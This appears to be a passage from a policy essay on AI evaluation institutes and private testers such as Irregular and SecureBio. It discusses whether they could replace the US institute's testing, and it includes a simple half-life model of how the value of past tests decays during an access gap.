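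Private evaluators covered some of the same subjects. Irregular tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability alongside both government institutes. Two months later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* described tests for which OpenAI had disabled its filters against dangerous biology requests. AISI had received similar access for hacking tests, so private evaluators can evidently get this kind of access too. But these examples come from 2026 and do not show that private evaluators replaced anything the US institute dropped in 2025.

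The US government became more interested in testing again when models became more dangerous, partly because of a developer's own assessment. The White House began to reconsider its approach after Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Cybersecurity Dive described the institute's new voluntary evaluations in 2026 as a significant reversal for the Trump administration.

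Evaluation research also continued to grow. The number of safety papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences doubled in 2025, the year of the disruption. This is evidence against the idea that the whole field depended on the US institute. It is weak evidence about government institutes in general, because AISI was expanding at the time and researchers had started many of the 2025 papers in 2024.

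### Why a short gap can mislead

An institute's past work remains useful after it stops testing. Suppose that the value of this work halves every h months, because newer models make old tests too easy. After a gap of g months, the share of the value that remains is

remaining value = 2^(−g/h)

If the half-life h is six months, about 94% remains after 17 days, 79% after nine weeks and 25% after a year. Six months is an assumption, but a 17-day gap would look fairly harmless with any plausible figure.

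A short gap can also make an institute look harder to replace than it is. Nobody would build a private cyber range or recruit a new team in 17 days, especially if AISI might regain access at any moment. If the loss were permanent, Anthropic could pay Irregular for more tests, or donors could help METR expand into testing hacking ability. Some replacements would probably appear, though they might take a year and be worse than AISI's tests.

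Losing an established institute is also different from never having had one. By 2026, developers had spent more than two years learning to work with outside testers, and removing AISI's access could not undo that. If AISI had never existed, other organisations would have had those years to develop alternatives.
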